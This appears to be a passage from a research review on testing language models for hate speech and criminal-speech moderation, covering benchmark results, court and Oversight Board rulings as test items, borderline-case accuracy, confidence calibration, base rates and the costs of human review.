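GermEval, a series of competitions on German-language data, included a task on criminal speech in 2026. The task covered insult and defamation under sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code, so its results are only indirectly relevant to incitement. But it tested newer models, and one team reached the opposite conclusion about legal detail.

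Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, used 3,263 labelled tweets, about 13% of them criminal. The labels are based on six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the tweet disparages a living person or a specific group. The team tested four open models with increasing amounts of legal detail. Average macro-F1 rose from 0.53 when the prompt named only the legal sections to 0.59 when the model made each of the six decisions in a separate prompt.

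OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.44 when given only the names of the sections, and 0.72 when it made separate decisions with eight labelled examples for each. The examples may account for some of the gain, because they were added along with the separate decisions. They raised the open models' average from 0.50 to 0.57.

It isn't clear why detail helped here but not in Ludwig's study. The models here are newer, the offences are different, and the labels come from the same six decisions that appear in the prompts. Von Cossel's newer models also became more precise with separate questions on section 130 itself, so the models' age may partly explain the difference.

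Even in their best setups, the open models missed between 26% and 57% of the tweets labelled criminal in the reference data, and most of the tweets they flagged were not labelled criminal. A simple program that copied the label of the most similar training tweet got a macro-F1 of 0.64, higher than the best result of two of the four models. Gnadt and colleagues recommend using the models to sort posts for human review rather than to moderate on their own.

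Research labels can also differ from rulings when a tweet makes a factual accusation. The labelling scheme stops the assessment at that point, because a court would have to hear evidence on whether the accusation is true. Gnadt and colleagues resolved such undecided cases as "not punishable" in their own step-by-step annotations, although a court that heard the evidence might convict.

### Ten judgments from Strasbourg

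Vargas Penagos (2024), in *ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Facebook should remove the disputed statements from ten judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and compared their answers with the Court's rulings. The Court had found the expression protected in five cases, including those of Savva Terentyev, a Russian blogger, and Doğu Perinçek, who had called the Armenian genocide an "international lie". It had not found the expression protected in the other five, which included cases about leaflets degrading gay people and a bishop's denial of the Holocaust.

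He describes the test as qualitative, and ten cases are too few for precise rates. Both models are also long out of date. The test is still informative because four of its seven prompts contained the six Rabat factors, and one of those four contained no other human rights standard. Every prompt included Facebook's hate speech policy. The table shows what else each prompt contained and the share of verdicts that were "remove".

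| Added to Facebook's policy | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 46% |
| Council of Europe recommendation on hate speech | 79% | 72% |
| The Court's principles on hate speech | 90% | 83% |
| The six Rabat factors | 64% | 95% |
| All three of these standards | 68% | 84% |
| All three, and Facebook's exception for newsworthy posts | 47% | 45% |
| All of that, and the Court's principles on free expression | 55% | No verdicts |

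The experts who wrote the Rabat factors wanted a high threshold for restricting speech, but adding the factors to the prompt doubled GPT-3.5's removals. The published rates are consistent with 19 "remove" verdicts out of 20. Nine of those 19 matched the Court's decisions. Removing everything would have given almost the same result. The prompt named the factors but usually included only the disputed text, so the model had little evidence about the audience or the likelihood of harm.

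GPT-4's other scores for the Rabat prompt are unusable because they can't all be right if its removal rate was 64%. Vargas Penagos reports that GPT-4 caught every unprotected statement with this prompt, and that across the prompts its precision was never below 47% and it wrongly removed at least 58% of protected statements.

Adding an exception for newsworthy posts to the prompt brought removals down to about half, close to the Court's split. GPT-3.5's improvement is partly accidental. Under the earlier prompts, it had always removed the interview from *Jersild v. Denmark*, in which a journalist let members of a racist group air their views and the Court protected his right to broadcast them. With the longer prompt, it returned an error message instead of a verdict, so its most consistent mistake seems to have been left out of the calculation.

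The models also grouped the statements differently depending on the prompt. GPT-3.5 gave a single verdict on Perinçek's three statements under one prompt and three verdicts under another. Testers should submit each statement separately so that every prompt yields the same number of verdicts.

The Court and the models also applied different standards. The Court decides whether a country violated someone's freedom of expression by punishing them, and it leaves national courts some room for judgement. Facebook's policy concerns attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion. One of the unprotected cases involved a rapper who had attacked Spain's former king and supported members of a terrorist group. A model that left his tweets up could be applying the hate speech policy correctly, but the test would count that as a miss. Vargas Penagos accepts that the Court's outcomes and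 a platform's need not match. A study that measures agreement with the Court has to prompt the models to decide whether the punishment violated the speaker's freedom of expression.

### Why appealed cases are unusual

National courts had penalised the speakers in all ten cases, including the five that the Court later protected. A model that always agreed with the national courts would therefore have wrongly removed every protected statement. GPT-3.5's 91% rate of wrong removals under the Rabat prompt was measured on speech that a court had found unlawful, so it can't be applied to ordinary permitted posts.

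The Oversight Board's cases are selected too. In the decision on the UK riots, Meta had left up all three posts and the Board wanted all three removed, so a program that always answered "remove" would have scored 100%. Testers who collect rulings should compare the model with simple programs like this one and one that always reverses the decision under appeal. Also testing the model on ordinary posts with expert labels, and reporting those results separately, would show how much of the error comes from the difficulty of the cases.

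### Rulings the model may already know

Courts and the Oversight Board publish their decisions, so a model may have read the answer during training. Vargas Penagos also built two customised versions of ChatGPT and gave them the Court's guide to its free expression case law and its factsheet on hate speech. The version that also had Facebook's rules cleared the Jersild interview when the prompt explained who the speakers were, and in one explanation it compared the interview to the Jersild judgment itself. It may have known the case from training or found it in the guide, so its verdict is weak evidence that it could decide an unfamiliar case correctly.

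A model can recognise a case and still get the answer wrong. The same chatbot cited the Perinçek judgment as a reason to restrict Perinçek's statements, although the Court had protected them.

Vargas Penagos suggests that putting rules in the prompt reduces this problem somewhat, but a model can recognise a case whatever rules it has been given. The safest test uses rulings from after the model's training ended. For older rulings, the tester can ask the model to name the case, then change the names, places and other details that don't affect the outcome and see whether the verdict changes. A model that gets the original right and the altered version wrong probably remembered the ruling. The background documents in the prompt must also leave out the ruling and any later text that discusses it.

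### Turning a Board decision into a test item

Vargas Penagos used only European Court judgments, while Luo, Ludwig and Gnadt scored their models against research labels. None of these tests shows how often a model would agree with the Oversight Board. A tester can build such a test from the Board's published decisions. One of the posts from the UK riots, the image of Muslim men chasing a toddler, would become this item:

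| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Post | An image of four Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a crying toddler past Parliament while a plane flies towards Big Ben |
| Date | 31 July 2024 |
| Facts known that day | A teenager had killed three girls in Southport; false rumours called him a Muslim asylum seeker; a group had attacked a mosque the day before |
| Facts to leave out | The later riots, Meta's crisis designation on 6 August and the Board's decision |
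| Policy | The full text of the version that the Board applied |
| Verdict | Remove |
| Context | Severe unrest directed at Muslims and migrants |
| Speaker | No finding of particular influence |
| Intent | No separate finding, so not scored |
| Content and form | Hostile to Muslims in general; the Board rejected Meta's view that the image referred to one man |
| Extent | About 1,000 views, with a risk of going viral during the disorder |
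| Likelihood | Significant |

The model receives the first three parts and the policy, and the tester keeps the rest as the answer key. The view count needs care because the total of about 1,000 was recorded later, and the figure on 31 July was probably lower. The background should come from news reports of the time, since the Board's summary may emphasise the facts that supported its conclusion. Ideally, whoever writes the background doesn't know the verdict.

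A model can match every finding in this key and still get the verdict wrong if software combines the findings under a rule that requires every factor to be met. That rule would clear this post, because the user had no particular influence and the audience was small. The Board weighed the factors together, so a fair test has to use a rule that allows this. The entry for intent should stay empty, because if the tester fills it in by guessing the Board's view, the item no longer measures agreement with the Board on that factor.

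### Whether precedents help

A model could also receive earlier decisions along with the rule, as a judge would. Chen and Zhang tested this in *Case Law Grounding* (2025), using moderators' decisions from three Reddit communities and toxicity ratings by two groups of people. For each new post, their system retrieves up to 15 past cases with similar wording, and a language model separately decides whether each is a valid precedent. Software then derives the verdict from the decisions in the cases the model selected, so these precedents are binding.

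In four of the five groups, this raised accuracy by 21 to 33 percentage points compared with giving the model the written rules. In the fifth, the Reddit community AmItheAsshole, the gain was 11 points and not statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's moderators were more tolerant of ambiguous posts.

Accuracy depended a lot on whether the precedents were binding. In a parallel experiment, people saw the same kind of past cases but could decide freely, and in four of the five groups they were not significantly more accurate than people who had only the rules. The researchers did not run this experiment with the language model because the full set of precedents would not fit in one prompt.

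Lu and colleagues go further and leave the language model out of the final verdict. Their system for RedNote uses a model only to summarise each post and pick out the risky phrases. It then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000, and each case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its label. If no case is similar enough, a person decides. When the policy changes, the operator relabels the affected cases without changing the models.

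Before the policy change, the system's average recall across the four risk levels was 84% and its precision was 85%. After the change, both were 83%. The model that had only the policy in its prompt scored about half. A fairer test would also give the prompted model past cases with the new labels. The results come from the platform's own researchers.

Both studies show that precedents help a system reproduce an organisation's past decisions when many similar decisions are available. Courts and the Oversight Board have far fewer than 40,000 rulings on hate speech, and their rulings often depend on facts outside the text. Perinçek and the bishop both denied a genocide, but the Court protected only Perinçek's speech. A system that matched the cases by wording could easily copy the wrong outcome. The Khumalo and Terentyev cases would cause the same problem.

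Examples mattered less in the German studies, which are closer to legal standards. In Ludwig's study, examples from case law helped one model greatly when paired with definitions, but did little or nothing for the others. Gnadt and colleagues found that labelled examples helped, but that retrieving the most similar ones was barely better than picking them at random. A single fixed set, which they chose by trying many combinations, did better than either.

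A tester can check whether precedents help a model match a particular tribunal's verdicts by running the same cases with no precedents, with random ones and with the most relevant ones. The model should be given only rulings older than the post, and each summary should include the facts on every factor as well as the disputed words. If random precedents help as much as relevant ones, the model has probably learned how often the tribunal finds a violation rather than how it reasons. Pairs such as Perinçek and the bishop are especially useful for this test because their wording is similar but the verdicts differ.

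## Accuracy on extreme and borderline cases

Cases that reach a tribunal are usually disputed, while HateCheck leaves out the sentences its annotators disagreed on. A model could get 60% of rulings and 95% of HateCheck sentences right only because the rulings include far more hard cases. Testers should therefore report accuracy on extreme and borderline cases separately.

### How the mix decides the score

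Suppose model A judges 97% of extreme cases and 65% of borderline ones correctly, while model B judges 94% and 80% correctly. Their overall accuracy depends on the test set:

| Share of borderline cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 94% |
| 10% | 94% | 93% |
| 30% | 87% | 90% |
| 50% | 81% | 87% |

Model A has the higher overall accuracy only if fewer than one case in six is borderline. Even when a tenth of the cases are borderline, they account for more than half of its mistakes. If the tester publishes separate accuracies for extreme and borderline cases, an operator can calculate the overall accuracy for any other mix by multiplying each accuracy by that type's share of the posts and adding the results.

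Published scores for the same system can differ widely between test sets. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, report an average F1 of 0.92 for OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard on the machine-written sentences of GPT-HateCheck. The two systems scored 0.77 and 0.74 on a collection of ten human-labelled data sets.

Harder posts may explain part of that drop, but the labels in the collection are also worse. Machlovi and colleagues merged datasets with different standards under two labels, "safe" and "unsafe". The unsafe examples include "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child", and the unsafe categories include homonyms of slurs. A system that correctly clears such posts therefore loses points.

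### Sorting the cases before the test

If a tester labels posts as hard whenever the model misjudges them, the model's accuracy on the remaining posts is 100% by definition, and every model gets its own set of hard posts. The tester has to sort the posts using information that doesn't depend on the model's answers.

The most direct way to identify borderline posts is to have several experts label each post independently and see where they disagree. With only three experts per post, some borderline posts will still get unanimous labels. If 70% of all qualified people would call a post a violation, three experts would give the same verdict 37% of the time, and six would do so 12% of the time. The tester should also check whether one expert with an unusually low threshold for calling a post a violation causes most of the disagreements.

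A tester with only one expert can ask the expert to rate how clearly each post breaks or complies with the rule, and to note which factor decides it. Under a rule against calls to expel a group, "Deport them all" is a clearer violation than "Deport the ones who break the law". This method also records why a post is hard to judge, but it depends on one person's reading of the rule.

Severity ratings are the easiest way to find borderline cases, because some data sets already include them. For example, Machlovi and colleagues count a comment from the Measuring Hate Speech data set as unsafe if its score is above 0.5. Comments that score 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels despite being almost equally severe, so a tester could treat all comments near 0.5 as borderline. But severe wording doesn't always make a case easy. A newspaper can quote a call for killing without breaking any rule. A polite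 request that shops refuse to serve a minority may be a clear violation.

Borderline posts should stay in the data whichever method the tester uses. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), an early study of offensive language, found that posts annotators often disagreed on were still useful for training classifiers and that their labels were not random. It advises against removing such posts or choosing their labels effectively at random.

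### German comments about immigration

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert's agreement with ordinary labellers separately for easy and hard posts. The researchers collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. A language model picked out 25,974 that discussed immigration, and crowd workers labelled 5,000 of those as anti-immigrant or not. Most of the 5,000 got a single label, but 1,200 got three or six labels and became the test set.

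In a first pilot, ten workers received written guidelines and one question, which was whether the comment was anti-immigrant. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.175, barely better than chance. They seemed to draw the line between criticising a policy and attacking a group in different places. Hakimi and colleagues then split the task into two questions:

- Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy?
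- Does it portray these groups negatively, for example through hostility, stereotypes or deportation rhetoric?

After the question was split in two, a comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. Krippendorff's alpha was then 0.49 on 200 comments and 0.43 on another 950. The split may not explain all of the improvement, because new workers labelled the comments and the researchers dropped two of the eight. One had failed the attention checks, but the other had passed them and mainly disagreed with everyone else.

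The workers disagreed more about negative portrayal than about whether a comment referred to immigration. All six agreed that the comment "most of those who 'immigrate' don't work" (translated) was anti-immigrant, but they split four to two on a comment that the AfD party is "against criminal Ukrainians". One worker flagged 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition, while the other five each flagged 18% to 33%, so some of the splits reflect one person's broad reading of the rule.

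An expert then labelled 120 of the test comments without seeing the workers' answers.

| Workers' labels | Comments | Expert agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 81 | 78 (96.3%) |
| Split | 39 | 28 (71.8%) |
| All | 120 | 106 (88.3%) |

The expert's overall accuracy, like a model's, depends on the share of comments that are split. It would have been about 94% if a tenth of the comments had been split, and 84% if half had been. A model that scores 65% on split comments is only a few points behind this expert. But the expert judged 39 split comments, so the expert's true accuracy on such comments could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 83%.

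The split comments are also not necessarily borderline, since crowd workers may disagree about a comment that experts would all judge the same way. The share of unanimous comments is uncertain too. One table gives about 67% for the test set, but the appendix also gives rates of 89% and 96% for the comments with three labels. These can't both be right, and an alpha of 0.43 fits the 67% figure better.

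### How the models compared

Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 (122 billion parameters) label the same comments. This table covers all 5,000 comments that the workers labelled, of which the workers flagged 22.8%.

| Labeller | Comments flagged | Agreement with the workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 28.1% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 with reasoning, two questions | 37.3% | 77.6% |
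| Qwen3.5 without reasoning, two questions | 38.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.2, one question | 40.0% | 76.0% |
| A program that never flags anything | 0% | 77.2% |

Only GPT-5.2 with two questions clearly beat a program that never flags anything. Results were similar on the 1,200 test comments, where agreement ranged from 77.3% to 84.4% and that program would have scored 78.3%.

The sample makes the single-question prompt look somewhat worse than it was. The researchers deliberately chose the 5,000 comments so that GPT-5.2 had flagged 40% of them with that prompt, compared with 30% of all the immigration comments. The workers agreed with 76% of its decisions overall but only 49% of its flags, which implies that they agreed with about 94% of its decisions not to flag. If the sample had the same share of flagged comments as the full set, overall agreement would be about 80%.

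Hakimi and colleagues also report agreement with the expert's labels, but only for Qwen3.5 with reasoning. The model agreed with the expert on 91 of the 120 comments (75.8%), while the workers' majority agreed with the expert on 106. In 26 of the model's 29 disagreements, it flagged a comment that the expert cleared. With the expert's labels as the reference, these counts give a recall of 92% but a precision of only 56%.

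### Two typical errors

The expert's notes point to two main causes of the wrong flags. One is that Qwen3.5 sometimes inferred an immigrant target where the expert found no clear reference to immigrants. A short comment such as "They all have to go" could refer to refugees or to the government. The video it responds to would usually show which, but neither the models nor the people saw the videos.

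In other cases, the model treated criticism of immigration policy as hostility towards immigrants. The expert described one group of these comments as having a "restrictive position, but no clear derogation". Every version of the models also flagged a larger share of the comments about border control than the workers did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Many of those comments blamed politicians, such as one asking who had caused the events of 2015, when Germany opened its border to refugees.

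Some of these policy errors may come from the guidelines rather than the model. The guidelines in the two-question prompt count demands for stricter borders as a negative portrayal of immigrants, so a model that flags such a demand is following them, while the expert applied a narrower standard.

The wording of the prompts also complicates the comparison between asking one question and asking two. With one question, GPT-5.2 flagged 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition. With two, it flagged 34%, close to the workers' 33%. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that a separate question about the target stops the model from flagging every negative comment that contains immigration-related words. But the single-question prompt explicitly counted opposition to immigration policies as anti-immigrant, and the two-question prompt dropped that phrase, so some of the improvement could come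 from dropping it rather than from adding a question.

### Hard topics and easy ones

Hakimi and colleagues break the models' results down by topic rather than by whether the workers were unanimous. The topics still give a rough idea of how accuracy changes with difficulty:

| Topic | Two workers agree | GPT-5.2 agrees with workers | Qwen3.5 agrees with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the AfD | 95% | 96% | 94% |
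| Democracy and government | 84% | 91% | 87% |
| Germany in decline | 79% | 84% | 76% |
| Welfare and economic competition | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| Refugees and asylum policy | 65% | 68% | 72% |
| Ukraine and Ukrainians | 65% | 74% | 79% |

Both models used two questions here, and Qwen3.5 used reasoning. They generally agreed less with the workers on topics where the workers disagreed with each other, although Qwen3.5 did better on Ukraine than on three easier topics. The highest scores are partly due to how few violations those topics contain. The workers flagged only 5% of the comments supporting the AfD, so a model that cleared all of them would have agreed with the workers 95% of the time.

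A model can flag about the same share of comments as human raters but flag different ones. On 38 comments about Islam, GPT-5.2 flagged 63% and the workers flagged 66%, but they agreed on only half of the comments.

Other studies of offensive language also find that models are less accurate when human annotators agree less. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found this in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, which tested several models at different levels of agreement. Training the models on posts that annotators disagreed about improved both their accuracy and their match with human judgement. Von Cossel's models were less precise on posts labelled by a legal expert than on those where two laypeople agreed.

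### Implicit hate is a different kind of difficulty

A post can be hard for a model to classify even when informed readers would agree about it. *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian benchmark, separates explicit hate from implicit hate, which depends on hints or shared knowledge. A Llama 3 model trained for the task had an F1 score of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate. On implicit hate, its score was 2 for posts that relied on a cultural or historical reference, 4 for those that used sarcasm or figurative language, and 5 for those that used other indirect methods.

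Scores that low mean the model missed nearly all the implicit hate. References to culture and history were also the most common method, used in 48% of the implicit posts. A test set of mostly explicit insults would have hidden this failure.

Models can also wrongly flag harmless posts about sensitive subjects. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 and Mixtral tended to flag such posts, such as a news item about vandals targeting Black women's home in Maryland. GPT-3.5 was more balanced. All three models are now old, but the example shows why testers should match implicit hate with harmless posts on the same subjects. A model can raise its recall on implicit hate by flagging every mention of a group, without getting any better at judging which posts are hateful.

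The tester also needs many different examples of implicit hate. Sabadin and colleagues had only about 20 templates of this kind in each language, so chance differences between languages were about 1.7 times as large as they would have been with independent sentences.

### Two meanings of success on extreme cases

A model can correctly label an extreme post hateful but fail to recognize that it meets a particular grave factor, such as calling for killing. Suppose 100 posts call for the killing of a minority, and a model labels 98 of them hateful but answers yes to "Does this call for killing?" for only 70. An operator who removes the posts the model labels hateful would miss two, while one who relies on the model's answers to alert the police to calls for killing would miss 30.

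This gap is likely in practice, because Sachdeva and Boudol's models applied the general hate speech label freely but used the gravest items sparingly. In Luo's study, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake with an unfounded genocide charge.

Questions about specific attacks may still be more reliable than the general label. A 2026 conference abstract listed by MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, describes a test on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The models' answers about insults, humiliation and attacks correlated strongly with people's, but their answers about respect, sentiment and hate speech correlated negatively. This is surprising, since Sachdeva and Boudol found close agreement between models and people on disrespect. A scale numbered in the opposite direction could explain the reversal, and a tester should rule that out before attributing it to the model.

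### Whether confidence marks the borderline cases

If a model were less confident about borderline posts, an operator could use that to send them to human reviewers automatically. The evidence so far is discouraging. Lu, Ma and colleagues found that models were often overconfident on posts that divided annotators. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared models with strong safety training to "uncensored" ones and found overconfidence so widespread that they consider the models' self-reported certainty unreliable. All the models also had serious trouble with irony.

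The models with strong safety training were more accurate, at 69.0% compared with 64.1% for the other group. The 69.0% figure replaces the 78.7% reported in the paper's earlier version, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025).

Confidence can also be measured by the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025), a study of offensive political tweets, extracted these probabilities from three small models. In 84% of cases, the probability of "offensive" was above 0.95 or no higher than 0.05. Few tweets fell between those values, which is where an operator would look for borderline cases.

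Zhang, He and colleagues compared three measures of a model's confidence in its answers on implicit hate: the confidence it stated, how often its answers agreed across varied prompts, and the probability of its answer. The table gives the AUC for GPT-3.5, which here means the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

| Data set | Stated confidence | Agreement across prompts | Answer probability |
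|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| SBIC | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| ToxiGen | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The models classified ToxiGen most accurately, and their confidence was also most useful there for telling right answers from wrong ones. On Latent Hatred, where an operator would need more help finding mistakes, stated confidence identified them only slightly better than guessing. The probability of the answer was the best measure of confidence on every dataset. The stated confidence scores may partly reflect the prompt, whose six examples included scores of 60%, 70% or 90% that the model could imitate.

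Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, can be misleading for borderline cases. A model that states 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence scores can't be used to identify which posts are borderline.

Small classifiers trained on a language model's labels may have the same problem. Hakimi and colleagues trained four classifiers on 3,800 human labels and again on about 24,800 labels from each language model. Three of the four were more accurate with GPT-5.2's labels than with human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost. But the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11% to 30% of their mistakes with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% after training on human labels. With Qwen3.5's labels, the range was 21% to 39%. The study doesn't report confidence for equal amounts of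 training data, so the larger number of model labels could explain some of the difference.

One comment in the test set reads, in translation, "We take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by an emoji and "Leitkultur", a loaded German term for a dominant national culture. The writer could be mocking either tolerance or the demand that immigrants assimilate. Classifiers trained on all three sources of labels chose the reading that most of the workers had rejected, with 88% to 94% confidence.

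A tester can check whether a model's low confidence identifies borderline posts, meaning those on which experts disagree. Suppose experts disagree on 200 of 1,000 posts. Of the 200 posts on which the model is least confident, about 40 should be borderline by chance. If 50 are borderline, the model's confidence is almost useless for finding such posts, while if 150 are, it is a good guide. Even then, the other 50 borderline posts would go unnoticed, so the tester should also count how many of those the model got wrong.

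## Deciding which cases the model may settle

After testing, the operator has to decide what the model may do without a person checking it. The three main arrangements each depend on different test results.

| Arrangement | What the model decides alone | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The model screens and people decide | Which posts nobody looks at | Recall, and the share of posts it flags |
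| The model settles clear cases and passes on the rest | Some removals and some clearances | Precision among removed posts, missed violations among cleared ones, and whether low confidence picks out its mistakes |
| The model drafts a finding on each factor | Nothing | Accuracy on each factor, and how often reviewers correct a wrong finding |

### From the test set to a real feed

Precision depends on the base rate, so it is the result most likely to change when the model is used outside the test set. About 9% of the posts in von Cossel's main test were violations, far more than on most platforms. His scores imply that Mistral Large wrongly flagged about 17% of permitted posts when given the bare prompt and about 1.5% when asked a separate question for each factor. It caught 89% of violations in both cases.

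Suppose the model judges 100,000 posts, of which 500 (0.5%) are violations. It would catch 445 of them with either method. With the bare prompt, it would also flag about 16,900 permitted posts, for a precision of under 3%. Using separate questions would reduce these false flags to about 1,500 and raise precision to 23%.

The two false-alarm rates come from scores rounded to two decimals, so an operator should use the exact counts in von Cossel's repository. The choice of posts affects the rates more than rounding does. On the 102 posts that a legal expert labelled, which were probably harder, Mistral Large with separate questions caught 8 of 9 violations and wrongly flagged 7 of 93 permitted posts, or 7.5%. The true false-alarm rate on such posts could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

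This table shows the precision that each false-alarm rate would give at four base rates:

| Violations among the posts judged | Bare prompt (17%) | Separate questions (1.5%) | Separate questions, expert labels (7.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 87% | 57% |
| 0.5% | 2.6% | 23% | 6% |
| 0.29% | 1.5% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.025% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The 10% is typical of one queue of user reports at Google, where about nine in ten reports were unfounded, according to *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024). The last two rows are the shares of tweets that *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found to be hateful and violently hateful. The operator's choice of where to use the model therefore matters about as much as the prompt.

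The table illustrates a risk and is not a forecast. Most posts on an ordinary feed are about everyday topics, and a model would probably flag a smaller share of them than of the insults common in the German data. Reported posts are probably harder to classify than average, so the 10% row may be too optimistic.

An operator can also work backwards from the precision it needs. If b is the base rate and P the required precision, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

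recall × b / (1 − b) × (1 − P) / P

To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 0.5% and a recall of 0.89, a model can wrongly flag at most about 0.05% of permitted posts, or one in 2,000. To show with 95% confidence that it stays below that limit, a tester needs about 6,000 permitted posts with no wrong flags. A test set with 790 permitted posts, roughly the number in von Cossel's main test, is too small, because even if the model flagged none of them, its precision on the feed could still be as low as 54%.

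### One day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues sampled 540,000 tweets from all public tweets posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022, with 45,000 for each of eight languages and 45,000 for each of four countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time, with moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.50). The first author then checked every tweet that any of them had labelled hateful. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violently hateful. That comes to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages.

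Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, including any that users had deleted themselves. In the language samples, hateful tweets were at most about 3 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable tweets that weren't hateful. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, but with only 60 violent tweets, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of less than 15 points.

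An operator's millions of past removals would make poor reference labels if its enforcement resembles Twitter's, because they would be a poor guide to which posts were hateful. A fair comparison also has to account for these enforcement figures, since a mediocre model may still improve on a system that leaves four in five hateful posts online.

Tonneau and colleagues tested open classifiers, Perspective and GPT-5.1 on the tweets, and none combined high precision with high recall. They measured average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking would score about 0.003. Perspective did best in every language, scoring from 0.02 in Turkish to 0.31 in French, with 0.11 in English. Many of the highest-scoring tweets were crude but attacked no protected group.

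GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. The prompt may have caused some of its wrong flags. The labellers' definition listed groups such as races, religions and genders, while the prompt added age, disability and serious disease, and included a statement that hate speech often includes "subtle or implicit negativity". The model answered only yes or no, so we can't tell from the study how well it would have ranked the tweets.

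The classifiers were useful for ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a set of 100,000 tweets with 290 hateful ones, a team that read the 3,200 highest-scoring tweets would find about 145 of the hateful ones, compared with about 9 if it read 3,200 at random. Over 95% of the tweets the team read would still be permitted, so a high score justifies reviewing a tweet but is a very poor reason to remove it.

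### What human review would cost

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a team that reads the highest-ranked tweets first. Each moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators read every tweet, so the team finishes about 267 tweets a day per moderator. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, the team would prevent an average of 24.5% of engagement (likes, replies and shares) with hateful tweets across the six languages with published staffing.

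Going further would take many more people. The costs here are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Target in all eight languages | Three reviewers per tweet | One reviewer per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets | 21,665 moderators, 7.9% | 7,222 moderators, 2.6% |
| Find 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 moderators, 16.6% | 8,885 moderators, 5.5% |

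Preventing 80% of the engagement would cost 1.3% of revenue for English alone and about $21 million a year for German. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits.

That conclusion is plausible for English and German, but the simulation favours it in some ways. It assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read, and it counts only their wages as a cost. It also ranks tweets partly by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then measures success by that same engagement. Reviewers start only after those ten minutes, so the result depends on early engagement predicting later engagement well.

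A more serious problem for anyone applying an incitement standard is that the ranking formula multiplies the hate score by log(1 + engagement), so a tweet with no engagement yet scores zero. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement after ten minutes. A call to kill the neighbours tonight with no engagement yet would rank below a harmless joke with one like. Reach is one of the Rabat factors, but an operator who ranks by it should set aside part of the reviewers' time for the most severe posts, whatever their reach.

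### Screening and automatic removal at Google

Thomas and colleagues tried several ways of combining PaLM 2 with Google's human raters. That model is long out of date, so the results are mainly useful for comparing the arrangements.

On a set split evenly between hate speech and permitted comments, the model could screen out 87% of the permitted comments while passing on 95.5% of the hate speech for review. It could still screen out 75% of the permitted comments while passing on 99.1% of the hate speech. Removing hate speech without review was harder. At 95% precision, the model could remove 61% of the hate speech, and no cut-off reached 99% precision. The 95% figure depends on half of the comments being violations. At the same cut-off, precision would be about 69% in a queue with 10% violations and about 9% on a feed with 0.5%.

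Thomas and colleagues also ran the model on 2,700 items from the live queue of user reports, without letting it affect any decision. It could have removed 41.5% of the items from the raters' workload at a recall of 95.1%. If a tenth of the reports were justified, it would have cleared about 46% of the unfounded ones, roughly half the rate in the balanced test, and missed about 13 of 270 violations. The live prompt covered more than 20 policies, which probably explains part of the drop. Operators should expect a similar drop and test the model on their own queues, without letting it affect decisions, before relying on it.

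Missed violations are hard to count after launch. In the example with a base rate of 0.5%, Mistral Large with separate questions would miss 55 violations among about 98,000 cleared posts. A random check of 1,000 cleared posts would more likely than not find none. The operator should therefore check mostly posts that scored just below the cut-off, plus a smaller random sample to catch violations that the model scores very low.

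### Whether reviewers defer to the model

A common objection to all three arrangements is that a reviewer with a hundred posts an hour to read may just agree with a confidently worded draft without really checking it. Thomas and colleagues name this risk but didn't measure it.

They did measure whether the model's help made raters more accurate. For two weeks, raters who had volunteered saw the words that the model considered most relevant highlighted in each post. Compared with the previous two weeks, their precision rose by 11 percentage points and their recall by 9, with no significant change in speed. This is mildly reassuring, though there was no control group and the posts differed between the two periods. The average gain also doesn't show whether raters deferred to the model on posts where it was wrong.

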